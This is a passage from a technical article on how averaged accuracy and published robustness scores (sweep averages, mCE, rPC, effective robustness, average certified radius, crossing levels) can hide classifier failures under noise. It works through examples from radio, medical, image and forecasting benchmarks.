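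Easy levels can also make a harder task look easier, as in the two RadioML datasets. In *HFEMCNet*, a widely used network called MCLDNN averages 61.78% on the older dataset and 63.18% on the newer one. The newer dataset has six extra levels, from 20 to 30 dB, where MCLDNN scores about 98%. Over the levels both datasets share, it averages 52.7% on the newer one, 9.1 points lower than on the older. Correcting for chance reduces this difference to 7.3 points, so most of it does not come from the newer dataset's larger number of classes.

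### Splitting the range in two

Some radio papers report a separate average for strong noise, which can reveal a trade-off that the overall average hides. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* gives these figures for RadioML 2016.10a, where GAMC is the network that it proposes:

| Network | −20 to −2 dB | 0 to 18 dB | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMC | 43.41% | 88.80% | 66.14% |
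| KADNet | 36.86% | 92.45% | 64.66% |
| LENet-M | 35.87% | 93.44% | 64.63% |
| MCLDNN | 33.29% | 91.06% | 62.12% |
| PET-CGDNN | 32.55% | 90.84% | 61.65% |

GAMC has the highest average accuracy overall but the lowest at 0 dB and above. Its error rate in that range is 11.2%, about 1.7 times LENet-M's 6.6%, though the paper says that some networks "marginally exceed" GAMC there. A receiver would do better with LENet-M unless more than about 38% of its signals are below 0 dB, assuming an even spread within each half of the range.

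Tahi and colleagues report a gain that comes mostly under strong noise. Their network averages 67.74% accuracy over all noise levels, 5.95 points more than the MCLDNN baseline. The gain is 9.32 points at 0 dB and below, which leaves an average of 1.8 points above 0 dB. However, the network receives the true noise level as an extra input. A version that had to estimate the noise level from the signal gained less than one point, both overall and at 0 dB and below.

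Even a separate average needs a stated range. *Modulation-Prior Enhanced Cross-Modal Graph Learning for Low-SNR Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Su, Luomei and colleagues, 2026) defines low SNR as −20 to 0 dB and reports a lead of 6.90 points over the strongest competitor in that range. The GAMC comparison stops at −2 dB. Accuracy is already high at 0 dB, so including that level raises HFEMCNet's average from 32.6% (−20 to −2 dB) to 37.8% (−20 to 0 dB). The longer range still contains several levels where accuracy is near chance, which reduce the average gap between networks.

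Splitting the range doesn't help with very small differences in the overall average. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* reports that its network beats the best competitor by 0.74 points on RadioML 2016.10a. In the same paper, the MCLDNN baseline averages 60.99%, while the three other 2026 papers that report it give 61.78%, 61.79% and 62.12%. MCLDNN's average therefore varies by 1.1 points across papers, probably because training and the choice of test signals differ. A lead of 0.74 points is convincing only if it holds when researchers train both networks several times under the same conditions.

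### Averages within a single level

The accuracy at one noise level is itself an average over classes, so it can hide poor accuracy on one class. The network in *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* recognises fewer than half of the wideband FM signals even at 12 dB, and often mistakes them for a form of amplitude modulation. The paper attributes this to silences in the source audio, which leave both kinds of signal as plain, unmodulated waves. With 11 equally frequent classes, getting half of one class wrong lowers accuracy by only 4.5 points, so neither the sweep average nor the accuracy curve would reveal the problem.

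Some systems add another layer of averaging by dividing a recording into short windows, labelling each window and combining the labels. Suppose a classifier has two possible answers and takes a majority vote over 15 windows, with independent errors. If it is right on 95% of windows, the vote is right almost every time. If noise lowers its accuracy per window to 70%, the vote is still right 95% of the time. At 60% per window, the vote is right 79% of the time, and at 50% it is right half the time. Voting therefore keeps the accuracy curve flat while the window labels get worse, and then makes it fall steeply. Errors within one recording are usually correlated, which weakens the effect.

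Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, studied this kind of problem in detecting heart murmurs from sound recordings of 942 patients. Murmurs were labeled present in 19.0% of patients, unknown in 7.2% and absent in 73.8%. They rebuilt two published systems, HMS-Net and BiLSTM, and tested them with four types of noise, each at four strengths. They compared each system's own rule for combining its answers with a simple majority vote. The main score was weighted accuracy, which counts patients with a murmur five times and unknown cases three times.

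HMS-Net's own rule favours finding a murmur. It labels a recording "present" if the windows with that label add up to at least three seconds, and one such recording is enough to label the patient "present". Without added noise, this rule scored 2.9 points higher than majority voting. When salt-and-pepper noise corrupted 1%, 5% and 10% of the samples, the advantage grew to 7.3, 16.8 and 13.4 points, because the score fell further under majority voting. Ladislaus and colleagues conclude that noise makes the windows disagree and that HMS-Net's rule hides this.

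The growing advantage may have another explanation. A system that labelled every patient "present" would have a plain accuracy of 19% but a weighted accuracy of about 50%. Under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, HMS-Net's plain accuracy fell to 23%, as one would expect if it labelled nearly every patient "present". HMS-Net's own rule for combining windows might then score well because weighted accuracy rewards that label, not because the rule combines the windows sensibly. Counts of each predicted label would help to settle this, but the paper does not report them. The dataset also has no correct labels for individual windows, so the errors within a recording are inferred.

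BiLSTM's plain accuracy stayed between 68% and 79% under all the noise tested, but this is weak evidence that the system still detects murmurs, because always answering "absent" would score 73.8%. After further training on noisy recordings, its weighted accuracy rose in all eight comparisons that used majority voting and fell in all eight that used its own rule. Only two of these changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The eight comparisons also share the same patients, so they are not independent confirmations of the pattern.

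The effect of training on noisy recordings also depended on the choice of score. Under mild salt-and-pepper noise, this training lowered HMS-Net's plain accuracy by 8.3 points but its weighted accuracy by only 0.7. The system had become better at recognising murmurs and worse at recognising their absence, which counts least in the weighted score.

Accuracy per patient is the right measure if a clinic needs one answer per patient and records as much sound as the test did. Patients in this dataset had up to six recordings, with a median of four. A clinic that makes only one recording per patient would lose some of the benefit of combining answers from different windows, and the test's accuracy per patient can't show how much.

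### When the average is the right number

The sweep average is the right measure if the tested noise levels occur equally often in use and all errors are equally serious. It then equals the expected share of correct answers, and A and B would make the same number of errors. If some levels are more common than others, an average weighted by how often each level occurs gives the expected share instead.

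The average also ranks two classifiers reliably if one is more accurate at every level, because any weighting gives the same order. HFEMCNet averages 62.61% on RadioML 2016.10a and CLDNN averages 51.34%. HFEMCNet scores higher at all 20 levels, so it would lead for any mixture of them. It also has a higher average than MCLDNN, 62.61% to 61.78%, but that order can reverse if the mixture favors the levels from −16 to −8 dB. MCLDNN is more accurate at each of those levels, by 3.4 points at −8 dB.

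Averages also have practical advantages. Their smaller sampling error helps researchers detect small changes between versions of the same classifier, and having one number per model makes it easier to compare hundreds of models. Averaging over a fixed range also limits selective reporting, since researchers can't choose only the levels where their model does best. Suman and Qu emphasise a gain of 14 points over DAE between −8 and 2 dB, where their network has its largest advantage. The gain over the whole sweep is 4.8 points, which is a useful check on the larger figure even though the sweep includes many levels at which the networks could hardly differ.

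Publishing the individual accuracies beside the average takes little space and lets readers check the calculation. For a network called GRU, *HFEMCNet* lists 26 accuracies on RadioML 2018.01a that average 62.3%, but the paper's summary gives 48.50%. One of the 26 may be a misprint, since it is lower than the accuracy at the next noisier level, but correcting it would change the average by less than a percentage point.

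## Summary scores in published benchmarks

Few benchmarks use the plain sweep average as their main score. Most compare it with the errors of an older network, the model's own clean performance, or the performance its clean accuracy would predict. Which model ranks first often depends on the comparison, and a model that was poor on clean inputs can lead on a relative score while making far more errors under noise than its competitors. Almost all of these scores also average over noise levels, so, like the plain average, they can hide a failure at one level.

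### Corruption error on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper), and the others include blur, weather and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single score for all 75 conditions, but some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabels 92.3% of images under impulse noise and 56.5% under changes in brightness. They therefore divide each classifier's errors by AlexNet's. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is

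CE = (E₁ + E₂ + ... + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + ... + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. Both are usually percentages, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

For a single corruption, the CE equals (1 − average accuracy over the sweep) divided by the same quantity for AlexNet, so it ranks classifiers exactly as the sweep average does.

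Because the formula adds up the errors before dividing, the CE is a weighted average of the five ratios E/A. Each severity's weight is AlexNet's error there divided by AlexNet's total error, so the severities where AlexNet does worst count most. Suppose AlexNet's errors under Gaussian noise are 70%, 82%, 94%, 98% and 99%. (These five figures are invented, but their average matches the published 88.6%.) Severity 5 then has 22.3% of the weight and severity 1 has 15.8%. A classifier that halved AlexNet's error at severity 5 and matched it elsewhere would have a CE of 88.8, while one that halved it only at severity 1 would have a CE of 92.1. With an unweighted average of the ratios, both would score 90.

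AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so if the corruption doesn't lower that error, the weights of two severities can differ by a factor of at most 2.3.

Between corruptions, in contrast, dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to those that AlexNet handles well. Lowering a classifier's average error by one percentage point reduces its CE by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline could be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE would be the ordinary average error, without either kind of weighting.

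In their 2019 results, ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Its CE for Gaussian noise was 80, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 29%. Some models now do far better. In the 2025 tests by Kim and colleagues, the large transformer scored 76.6% with Gaussian noise, which is about ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images, though those tests used their own noise levels and don't give an mCE. Other recent models, such as the concept bottleneck models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026, still fail under strong noise.

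### Relative mCE

A classifier can get a good mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score that measures how much error the corruption adds:

relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + ... + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + ... + (A₅ − A₀)]

Here E₀ and A₀ are the clean errors of the classifier and of AlexNet. (The paper's formula lacks the brackets needed to show that the clean error is subtracted at every severity, but only this reading matches the published figures.) The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions.

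ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105.0, so by this score it was slightly less robust than AlexNet. The results for Gaussian noise show how that happened:

| | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11.4% | 45 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29% | 47 points |

AlexNet's accuracy falls by two points less than ResNet-50's, but ResNet-50 labels about two and a half times as many noisy images correctly. AlexNet's accuracy also has less room to fall, because it is only 56.5% on clean images.

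Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the better mean corruption errors (mCEs) came mostly from better clean accuracy. This is a reasonable conclusion about how much accuracy the networks lose on corrupted images, but it would be a poor reason to choose AlexNet for noisy images, because ResNet still has the lower mCE.

The relative score is also unstable when AlexNet loses little accuracy. Under JPEG compression, AlexNet loses only 17 points. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, loses about 40, which gives it a relative CE of 229 for this corruption. SqueezeNet's relative mCE is 117.9, but it would be 110 without JPEG compression.

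The mCE and relative mCE are most convincing when they agree. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but it made fewer errors on corrupted images and had both a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

### Mean and relative performance under corruption

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to a different task, in which a model has to find and label every object in a picture. They dropped the reference network. If P is the model's performance at one severity of one corruption, their two scores are

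mPC = average of P over all corruptions and severities

rPC = mPC / clean performance

For a classifier tested on one kind of noise, mean performance under corruption (mPC) is its average accuracy over the noise levels, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by its accuracy on clean inputs. Higher is better for both.

Their results on COCO, a standard set of photographs, use average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100:

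| Detector | Clean | mPC | rPC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% | 17.9 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% | 17.9 |

Cascade R-CNN does better than the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN on both clean and corrupted images, but its rPC is half a point lower, so choosing by rPC alone would mean picking the weaker detector.

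The rPC can also favour strong models. Three of the four detectors lose about 18 points, yet their rPCs range from 50.2% to 64.7%, because 18 points are a smaller share of a higher clean score. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the image network inside Faster R-CNN. Corruptions other than blur lowered the score by a roughly fixed number of points, regardless of the detector's clean score. They describe the stronger networks as relatively more robust, although these networks are no more robust than the weaker ones when measured by points lost. "Relative robustness" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether a score is the difference between corrupted and clean performance or the ratio of the two.

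Dividing by clean accuracy causes a further problem because guessing gets some answers right, so accuracy seldom falls to zero. A classifier that guessed at every noise level would have an rPC of 100%. Suppose noise lowers the accuracy of one two-class classifier from 60% to 55% and that of another from 95% to 80%. Their rPCs are 92% and 84%, so the first looks more robust. But guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task. After correction for chance, the first classifier falls from 20% to 10% and the second from 90% to 60%, so the second keeps more of its clean performance (67%, compared with 50% for the first).

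Michaelis and colleagues guard against such misreadings by ranking detectors on mPC and requiring every entry to their benchmark to report clean performance and rPC as well. A reader who has the clean performance and either mPC or rPC can calculate the other.

### Effective robustness

Subtraction and division both assume a simple relation between clean and noisy accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated the relation from data instead. They had a collection of 204 image models and tested them on photographs that differed from the training data. Their score is

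effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − β(clean accuracy)

where β is the accuracy that a typical model with the same clean accuracy would reach. They obtained β from a log-linear fit to models trained without any special method for improving robustness. In a noise sweep, the sweep average could take the place of accuracy on the changed images.

A training method can have a positive effective robustness score without being useful. Suppose typical models with 80% clean accuracy average 50% under noise, and those with 70% average 38%. If a new training method takes a model from 80% clean and 50% noisy accuracy to 70% and 45%, the model's effective robustness rises from zero to 7 points, but it becomes less accurate on both clean and noisy inputs.

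For this reason, Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the changed images after the intervention minus its accuracy on them before. In the example it is −5 points. They want both scores to be positive. Few of the models they tested in 2020 had two positive scores, and none had large values of both.

Effective robustness depends on which models go into the fit, so adding or removing other models can change a model's score even if its accuracy stays the same. The fit also requires a large collection of models, which most people running a sweep don't have.

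### Different scores, different winners

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these scores for the same seven models. The models forecast sensor readings from the last 96 hours of data, so the benchmark measures mean squared error instead of accuracy, and lower is better. Otherwise the test resembles a noise sweep. It adds one of eight faults to the input, such as Gaussian noise, drift, a stuck sensor or missing data, without changing the trained model or the correct answers. The severity of each fault varies evenly from zero to a fixed maximum.

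The table shows the results for road traffic recorded by 862 freeway sensors. SeasonalNaive, the reference model for mCE, repeats the last 24 hours. "Degradation" is the error on faulty data divided by the error on clean data, so it is the counterpart of rPC. Higher values of effective robustness are better.

| Model | Clean error | Mean error with faults | mCE | Mean degradation | Degradation for worst fault | Effective robustness |
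|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 1.270 | 1.381 | 1.000 | 1.087 | 1.210 | −0.062 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.740 | 0.537 | 1.081 | 1.177 | 0.043 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.563 | 1.071 | 1.284 | 0.045 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.463 | 1.111 | 1.265 | 0.037 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 0.702 | 0.509 | 1.113 | 1.290 | 0.028 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.587 | 0.423 | 1.296 | 1.676 | −0.034 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 0.778 | 0.561 | 1.293 | 1.911 | −0.076 |

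PatchTST has the lowest clean error, the lowest mean error with faults and the best mCE, but it ranks last on mean degradation. SeasonalNaive degrades much less, but its mean error with faults is 2.4 times PatchTST's. PatchTST's mean error with faults is also lower than the clean error of five of the other six models. The only error score on which PatchTST does not lead is the error at each model's own worst fault, which is 0.759 for PatchTST and 0.728 for ModernTCN.

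The results for an electricity transformer are more extreme. GRU ranks first on mean degradation (1.021), worst-fault degradation (1.064) and effective robustness. It also has the highest clean error of all seven models (0.664), which is worse than repeating yesterday's readings. Someone who chose GRU for its robustness would get larger errors with a healthy sensor than DLinear makes on average under its worst fault (0.548).

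Effective robustness should have corrected for GRU's poor clean performance, but it relies on a fit to seven models. That fit is weak, and Windmann and colleagues call it fragile.

The published relative mCE values probably don't measure the error that faults add. On the transformer data, GRU's relative mCE is 0.926, almost the same as its ordinary mCE of 0.936. But faults raise GRU's mean error by 0.015 and SeasonalNaive's by 0.094, a ratio of about 0.16. The relative and ordinary scores differ by at most 0.01 for every model on every dataset. This would happen if the calculation subtracted the clean error only once from a sum over many severities, as the formula without brackets suggests.

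In their main results, Windmann and colleagues report the clean error, the error at the model's worst fault, and the degradation at that fault. They put the error first for choosing a model to use. They prefer the worst fault to the average because they don't know how often each fault occurs, and averaging would mean assuming that all faults are equally common.

The same objection applies to severity, which they do average with equal weights before finding the worst fault. A model that fails only under the strongest noise can therefore get a moderate score for noise. When they gave more weight to mild faults, the model with the lowest worst-fault error changed on two of the four datasets, but the leaders on degradation stayed the same.

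A degradation score can also depend on the training run. Three runs of PatchTST on air-quality data had nearly equal errors on clean data, from 0.330 to 0.338, but their degradation scores under the worst fault were 1.35, 1.38 and 3.46.

### A robustness index without the size of the damage

Levene and Harris start from a bound on the error instead of its average. At each σ they draw fresh noise for the whole test set many times, calculate the error each time, and find the value that the error stays at or below in 95% of the draws. In their notation, the bound is the smallest θ for which

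P(error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.05

This protects against an unlucky draw, which a single run can't do, but it doesn't cover the choice of test inputs. With a large test set, the draws largely cancel out, so the bound is close to the average error and is not a worst case for individual inputs.

They divide the bound by the clean error and fit the result with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that can rise faster on one side of its midpoint than on the other:

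f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The curve rises from d to a. The parameter b sets how steeply it rises, and c is the noise level at which it rises fastest. The curve explains more than 99% of the variance in all five tasks.

To compare tasks, Levene and Harris rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled curve = (f(σ) − d) / (a − d)

A model's robustness index is the fraction of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 over which its curve lies below another model's, averaged over the other four models. The best possible score is 1. The next table lists the index alongside the size of the error. The last two columns are multiples of the clean error, and most of the values at σ = 1 come from evaluating the published fits.

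| Task | Robustness index | σ at which the bound doubles | Bound at σ = 1 | Upper limit of the fit (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.987 | 0.055 | 94 | 242 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.663 | 0.073 | 52 | 93 |
| Breast cancer | 0.404 | 0.303 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Heart disease | 0.276 | above 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.171 | 0.153 | 29 | 31 |

The index ranks the cancer-deaths model as the most robust, although that model's error bound doubles at σ = 0.055, a lower σ than for any other model. The heart-disease model has a much lower index, even though its error bound has still not doubled at σ = 1.

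Rescaling removes the size of the added error from the index. At σ = 0.5, the bound for cancer deaths is 26 times the clean error, but only 11% of the way to the curve's upper limit. The bound for heart disease is 1.5 times the clean error, but 37% of the way to its limit. The cancer-deaths model therefore scores better at this noise level. Multiplying all of a model's added error by 100 would leave its index unchanged, because b and c would stay the same.

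The upper limit of the curve for cancer deaths is also mostly guesswork. The curve is steepest at σ = 0.97 and the sweep stops at σ = 1, so there is almost no data on where it levels off.

Levene and Harris designed the index to compare the shapes of curves independently of scale, and it does. They don't rely on it to interpret a single model. For the two regression tasks, cancer deaths and flu vaccination, they recommend the noise level at which the bound doubles. For the three classification tasks, they prefer the "knee", the point where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest part. The knee is also a poor measure of damage. For cancer deaths it lies at σ = 0.41, where the bound is already 17.6 times the clean error, and for breast cancer the fitted knee is at σ = 0. The doubling level is easier to interpret for all five tasks.

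Doubling is still relative to the clean error, which can make a poor model look better than it is. For the classification tasks, the error is a Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, scaled from 0 to 1. The breast-cancer model's clean error is 0.020 and the heart-disease model's is 0.106. At σ = 1, the breast-cancer model's bound is about 0.105, five times its clean error but only about equal to the heart-disease model's clean error. The heart-disease model also had little room to get worse, since always giving both answers a probability of 50% would score 0.25, or 2.4 times its clean error.

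### Average certified radius

The last score averages over inputs at one noise level, and it shows what can happen when researchers train models to do well on an average. It comes from randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial changes. The method makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If p is the probability of that answer and is above 0.5, no change to the input shorter than

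R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the margin formula. For a linear classifier with two classes, R is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, with wrong answers counted as zero.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) shows that the average certified radius (ACR) can rank a useless classifier above a good one. Randomized smoothing estimates p, the probability of the classifier's most likely answer under noise, from N noisy copies of the input. It then uses a lower limit on p, usually with 99.9% confidence. Even if all N copies get the same answer, the limit is only 0.001^(1/N), or 0.871 for 50 copies. More copies raise this limit, which allows a larger certified radius.

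The example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier gives every input the same answer, so it is right on half of them and noise never changes its answer. The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority answer is always correct.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant answer | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
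| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier ranks higher, and its ACR grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

The radius R grows very steeply as p approaches 1. With 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to R as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong on most copies add nothing, so a researcher can raise ACR most by working on inputs that are already easy.

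Published training methods have had this effect. Sun and colleagues compared them with simple training on noisy images, using CIFAR-10 and three values of σ. These are some of the results at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | ACR | Accuracy | Correct and certified to radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 26.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 27.1% |
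| Easy inputs only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 29.0% |

The newer methods raise the ACR by about a third but lower accuracy by 6 points or more. They lose accuracy on hard inputs, where p was already low.

The bottom row is a method that Sun and colleagues built to test their explanation. It discards hard images during training, shows the easy ones more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. It had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three values of σ. On ImageNet, it achieved 85 to 97% of the best published methods' improvement over simple training. This is strong evidence that a researcher can improve the ACR by neglecting hard inputs. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted a model and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on the ACR alone.

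The newer methods certify more inputs at large radii. Sun and colleagues accept this as real progress, but they object to a score that lets this gain cancel the loss on hard inputs. If everyone uses the same number of noisy copies, they propose reporting the share of inputs that are correctly classified and certified at each radius, with the best σ chosen for that radius. If the number of copies varies, they propose publishing the whole distribution of p, measured with about 100,000 copies per input. One model is consistently better than another if it has a larger share of inputs above every value of p from 0.5 to 1.

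A noise sweep with repeated draws can provide a rougher version of this distribution at each noise level. It would distinguish a classifier that is right on 90% of the draws for every input from one that is always right on 90% of the inputs and always wrong on the rest. Both have 90% accuracy, but a majority vote over several independent readings would remove most of the errors only for the first classifier.

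## Finding where a classifier fails and deciding whether it is acceptable

A classifier is acceptable if it is accurate enough, for a stated purpose, at the noise levels it will meet in use. An evaluator can check this in five steps:

1. State the use and set the failure threshold.
2. Estimate how often each noise level will occur.
3. Inspect the accuracy at every level.
4. Find the crossing level and its uncertainty.
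5. Compute an average, if anyone needs one, with the frequencies from step 2 as weights.

The evaluator sets the threshold first, because someone who has already seen the accuracies can choose a threshold that a favoured classifier passes. They read the average last, since it can't show whether the classifier fails at some noise level.

### Setting the threshold

The failure threshold depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose a right answer saves one unit of money, a wrong answer costs c units, and giving no answer costs nothing. At accuracy a, an answer is worth a − c(1 − a) on average, which is positive only if

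a > c/(1 + c)

If the harm from an error equals the benefit of a right answer, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, and if it is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95%. People rarely know the harm and benefit exactly, so it often makes sense to try two or three thresholds.

The threshold must also be higher than the majority-class baseline, or a classifier that always gives the same answer could pass. If errors on one class are much more serious than others, such as missing a disease, the threshold should apply to the accuracy on that class.

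### Estimating how often each level occurs

The best way to estimate the frequencies is to collect inputs from the place where the classifier will work, measure the noise in each, and assign each to the nearest tested level. The evaluator can measure noise in speech from the pauses between words, which contain only noise, and in images from the variation in areas that should be uniform.

The shares of rare noise levels are the hardest to estimate. If 5 of 1,000 recordings are at level 10, the estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.2%. If none are, the true share could still be about 0.3%. These figures assume independent recordings, and a thousand recordings from one calm week aren't enough to estimate how noisy the winter will be.

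### Describing the failure

Three measures describe the bad part of an accuracy curve. The worst level is the lowest of the ten accuracies. The mean of the worst few levels averages, for example, the lowest three. The crossing level is the lowest tested noise level at which accuracy reaches or falls below the threshold. Here they are for the invented classifiers A, B and C, whose sweep averages were 73.8%, 73.8% and 89.3%:

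| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst level | 10% | 53% | 20% |
| Mean of the worst three levels | 21.3% | 58.0% | 71.3% |
| Crossing level, 80% threshold | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Crossing level, 50% threshold | 8 | none | 5 |

If the required accuracy is 80%, A passes up to noise level 7 and B only up to level 4. If it is 50%, A fails from level 8 onward and B never fails. So which classifier is better depends on the threshold, even though their average accuracies are equal.

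Each measure has a weakness. Accuracy at the worst level depends on where the sweep ends, since strong enough noise brings any classifier down to chance, and random error tends to make it look lower than it is. Averaging the worst three levels reduces the random error but can hide a single failure. C scores 71.3% despite its 20% at level 5. The crossing level doesn't show how badly the classifier fails or what happens at higher levels. B and C both cross 80% at level 5, but B has 78% accuracy there and C has 20%, and C recovers completely at higher levels. If accuracy recovers after a failure, the evaluator should list every failing level.

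The crossing level is an estimate too. With 1,000 test inputs, the joint 95% intervals for B are 81.6–87.9% at level 3, 78.3–85.2% at level 4, 74.1–81.5% at level 5 and 68.9–76.7% at level 6. The intervals at levels 4 and 5 both include 80%, so B's true crossing level could be 4, 5 or 6. A's is much more certain, because its interval is well above 80% at level 7 (90.4–94.9%) and well below it at level 8 (35.7–44.4%). A cautious evaluator would pass a classifier at a given level only if the whole interval is above the threshold. Under that rule, B would pass only through level 3.

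### Crossing levels in published benchmarks

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) presents MuViS-C, a benchmark that reports a crossing level alongside its averages. It tests models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as a tyre's temperature, from other sensors. These models output numbers instead of labels, so the benchmark measures error. It applies ten kinds of sensor failure, including noise, drift and a stuck reading, to one sensor channel at a time, at 20 severities from 0.05 to 1. The crossing level, called the baseline crossing severity, is the lowest severity at which any combination of failure and channel makes the model no better than always predicting the mean of the training data.

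On the vehicle dynamics data, the average error of XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, was only 18.7% above its clean error. Yet its crossing severity was 0.05, the lowest tested. Predicting the mean gives about 2.2 times XGBoost's clean error, so at that severity at least one combination of failure and channel already more than doubled the error. The average covers 2,200 conditions (ten failures, 11 channels and 20 severities), so a few very bad ones barely change it.

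The stuck reading is the most likely cause. At severity 0.05, the added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 times the channel's normal spread, and a constant offset is equally small. But a stuck sensor gives a constant reading at every severity, so the model loses the whole channel. If that is the cause, XGBoost crosses early because it depends heavily on one sensor, not because it fails under slight noise.

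TST-ISensD, a transformer trained with randomly missing channels, had a slightly larger average loss on the same data, at 21.7%, but didn't cross until severity 0.20. This is weak evidence that it is safer. The crossing severity is the minimum over 110 combinations of failure and channel, measured on only 280 test windows, so one unlucky result can determine it.

Across all nine models and nine datasets, the models differed significantly in average error and relative loss (p < 0.001 for both) but not in crossing severity (p = 0.187). The latter result doesn't show that the models are equally fragile, because nine datasets are few and the measure can't separate models that fail immediately. Of the 81 model-dataset pairs, 19 crossed at a severity of 0.05 and only six never crossed. Crossing severity is more useful for finding a dangerous weakness in one model than for ranking several.

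Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, use a similar measure for classification. They added noise or blur to medical images in 14 steps, ending with a completely black image. They followed only questions that MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, had answered correctly and confidently on the clean image. Their "breaking threshold" is the first severity at which the share of answers that are both correct and confident is no higher than the score from always naming the most common class. Because answers must be confident as well as correct, this threshold can come earlier than one based on accuracy alone. They also point out that the share can rise again at higher severities, so the first crossing is not necessarily permanent.

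### Weighting the levels

Suppose levels 1 to 10 occur with weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. With these weights, the expected accuracy is 96.0% for A and 85.9% for B. The plain averages were equal, but A is now ahead by about ten points because 98% of the inputs come from levels 1 to 7.

A's lead over B doesn't depend on precise weights, because B overtakes A only if about a quarter of inputs come from noise levels 8 to 10. Whether A meets an absolute requirement is more sensitive to the weights. If the application requires an expected accuracy of 95%, A fails once those levels make up 3.5% of inputs instead of 2%.

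Classifier A may be unacceptable even if the weights on the noise levels are exactly right. At levels 8 to 10, which occur 2% of the time, it is right on only 26% of inputs. Over a year of continuous use, that 2% is about a week. If the noisy inputs are scattered among cleaner ones, a system that combines recent answers can correct many of the errors. If they all come during one long storm, the system has a week of mostly wrong answers and no cleaner inputs to help correct them. The expected accuracy is 96.0% in both cases.

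Errors may also be more harmful when noise is severe, as with a collision warning in heavy rain. Levels 8 to 10 account for 2% of the inputs but 37% of A's errors. If an error at those levels does more than about 16 times as much harm as one at levels 1 to 7, B has the lower expected harm, despite making over three times as many errors in total.

The noise can depend on the class. A machine that is about to break down may be unusually loud, so the noise may be worst when there is a fault to detect. The evaluator should then estimate separate weights for each class, because weights estimated from all inputs together would mostly reflect healthy machines.

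### Failures with and without a warning

The harm from a failure also depends on whether anyone can detect it. Most classifiers assign each answer a probability, called its confidence. If confidence falls along with accuracy, the system can pass doubtful inputs to a person, but if confidence stays high as accuracy falls, it gives no warning of the failure.

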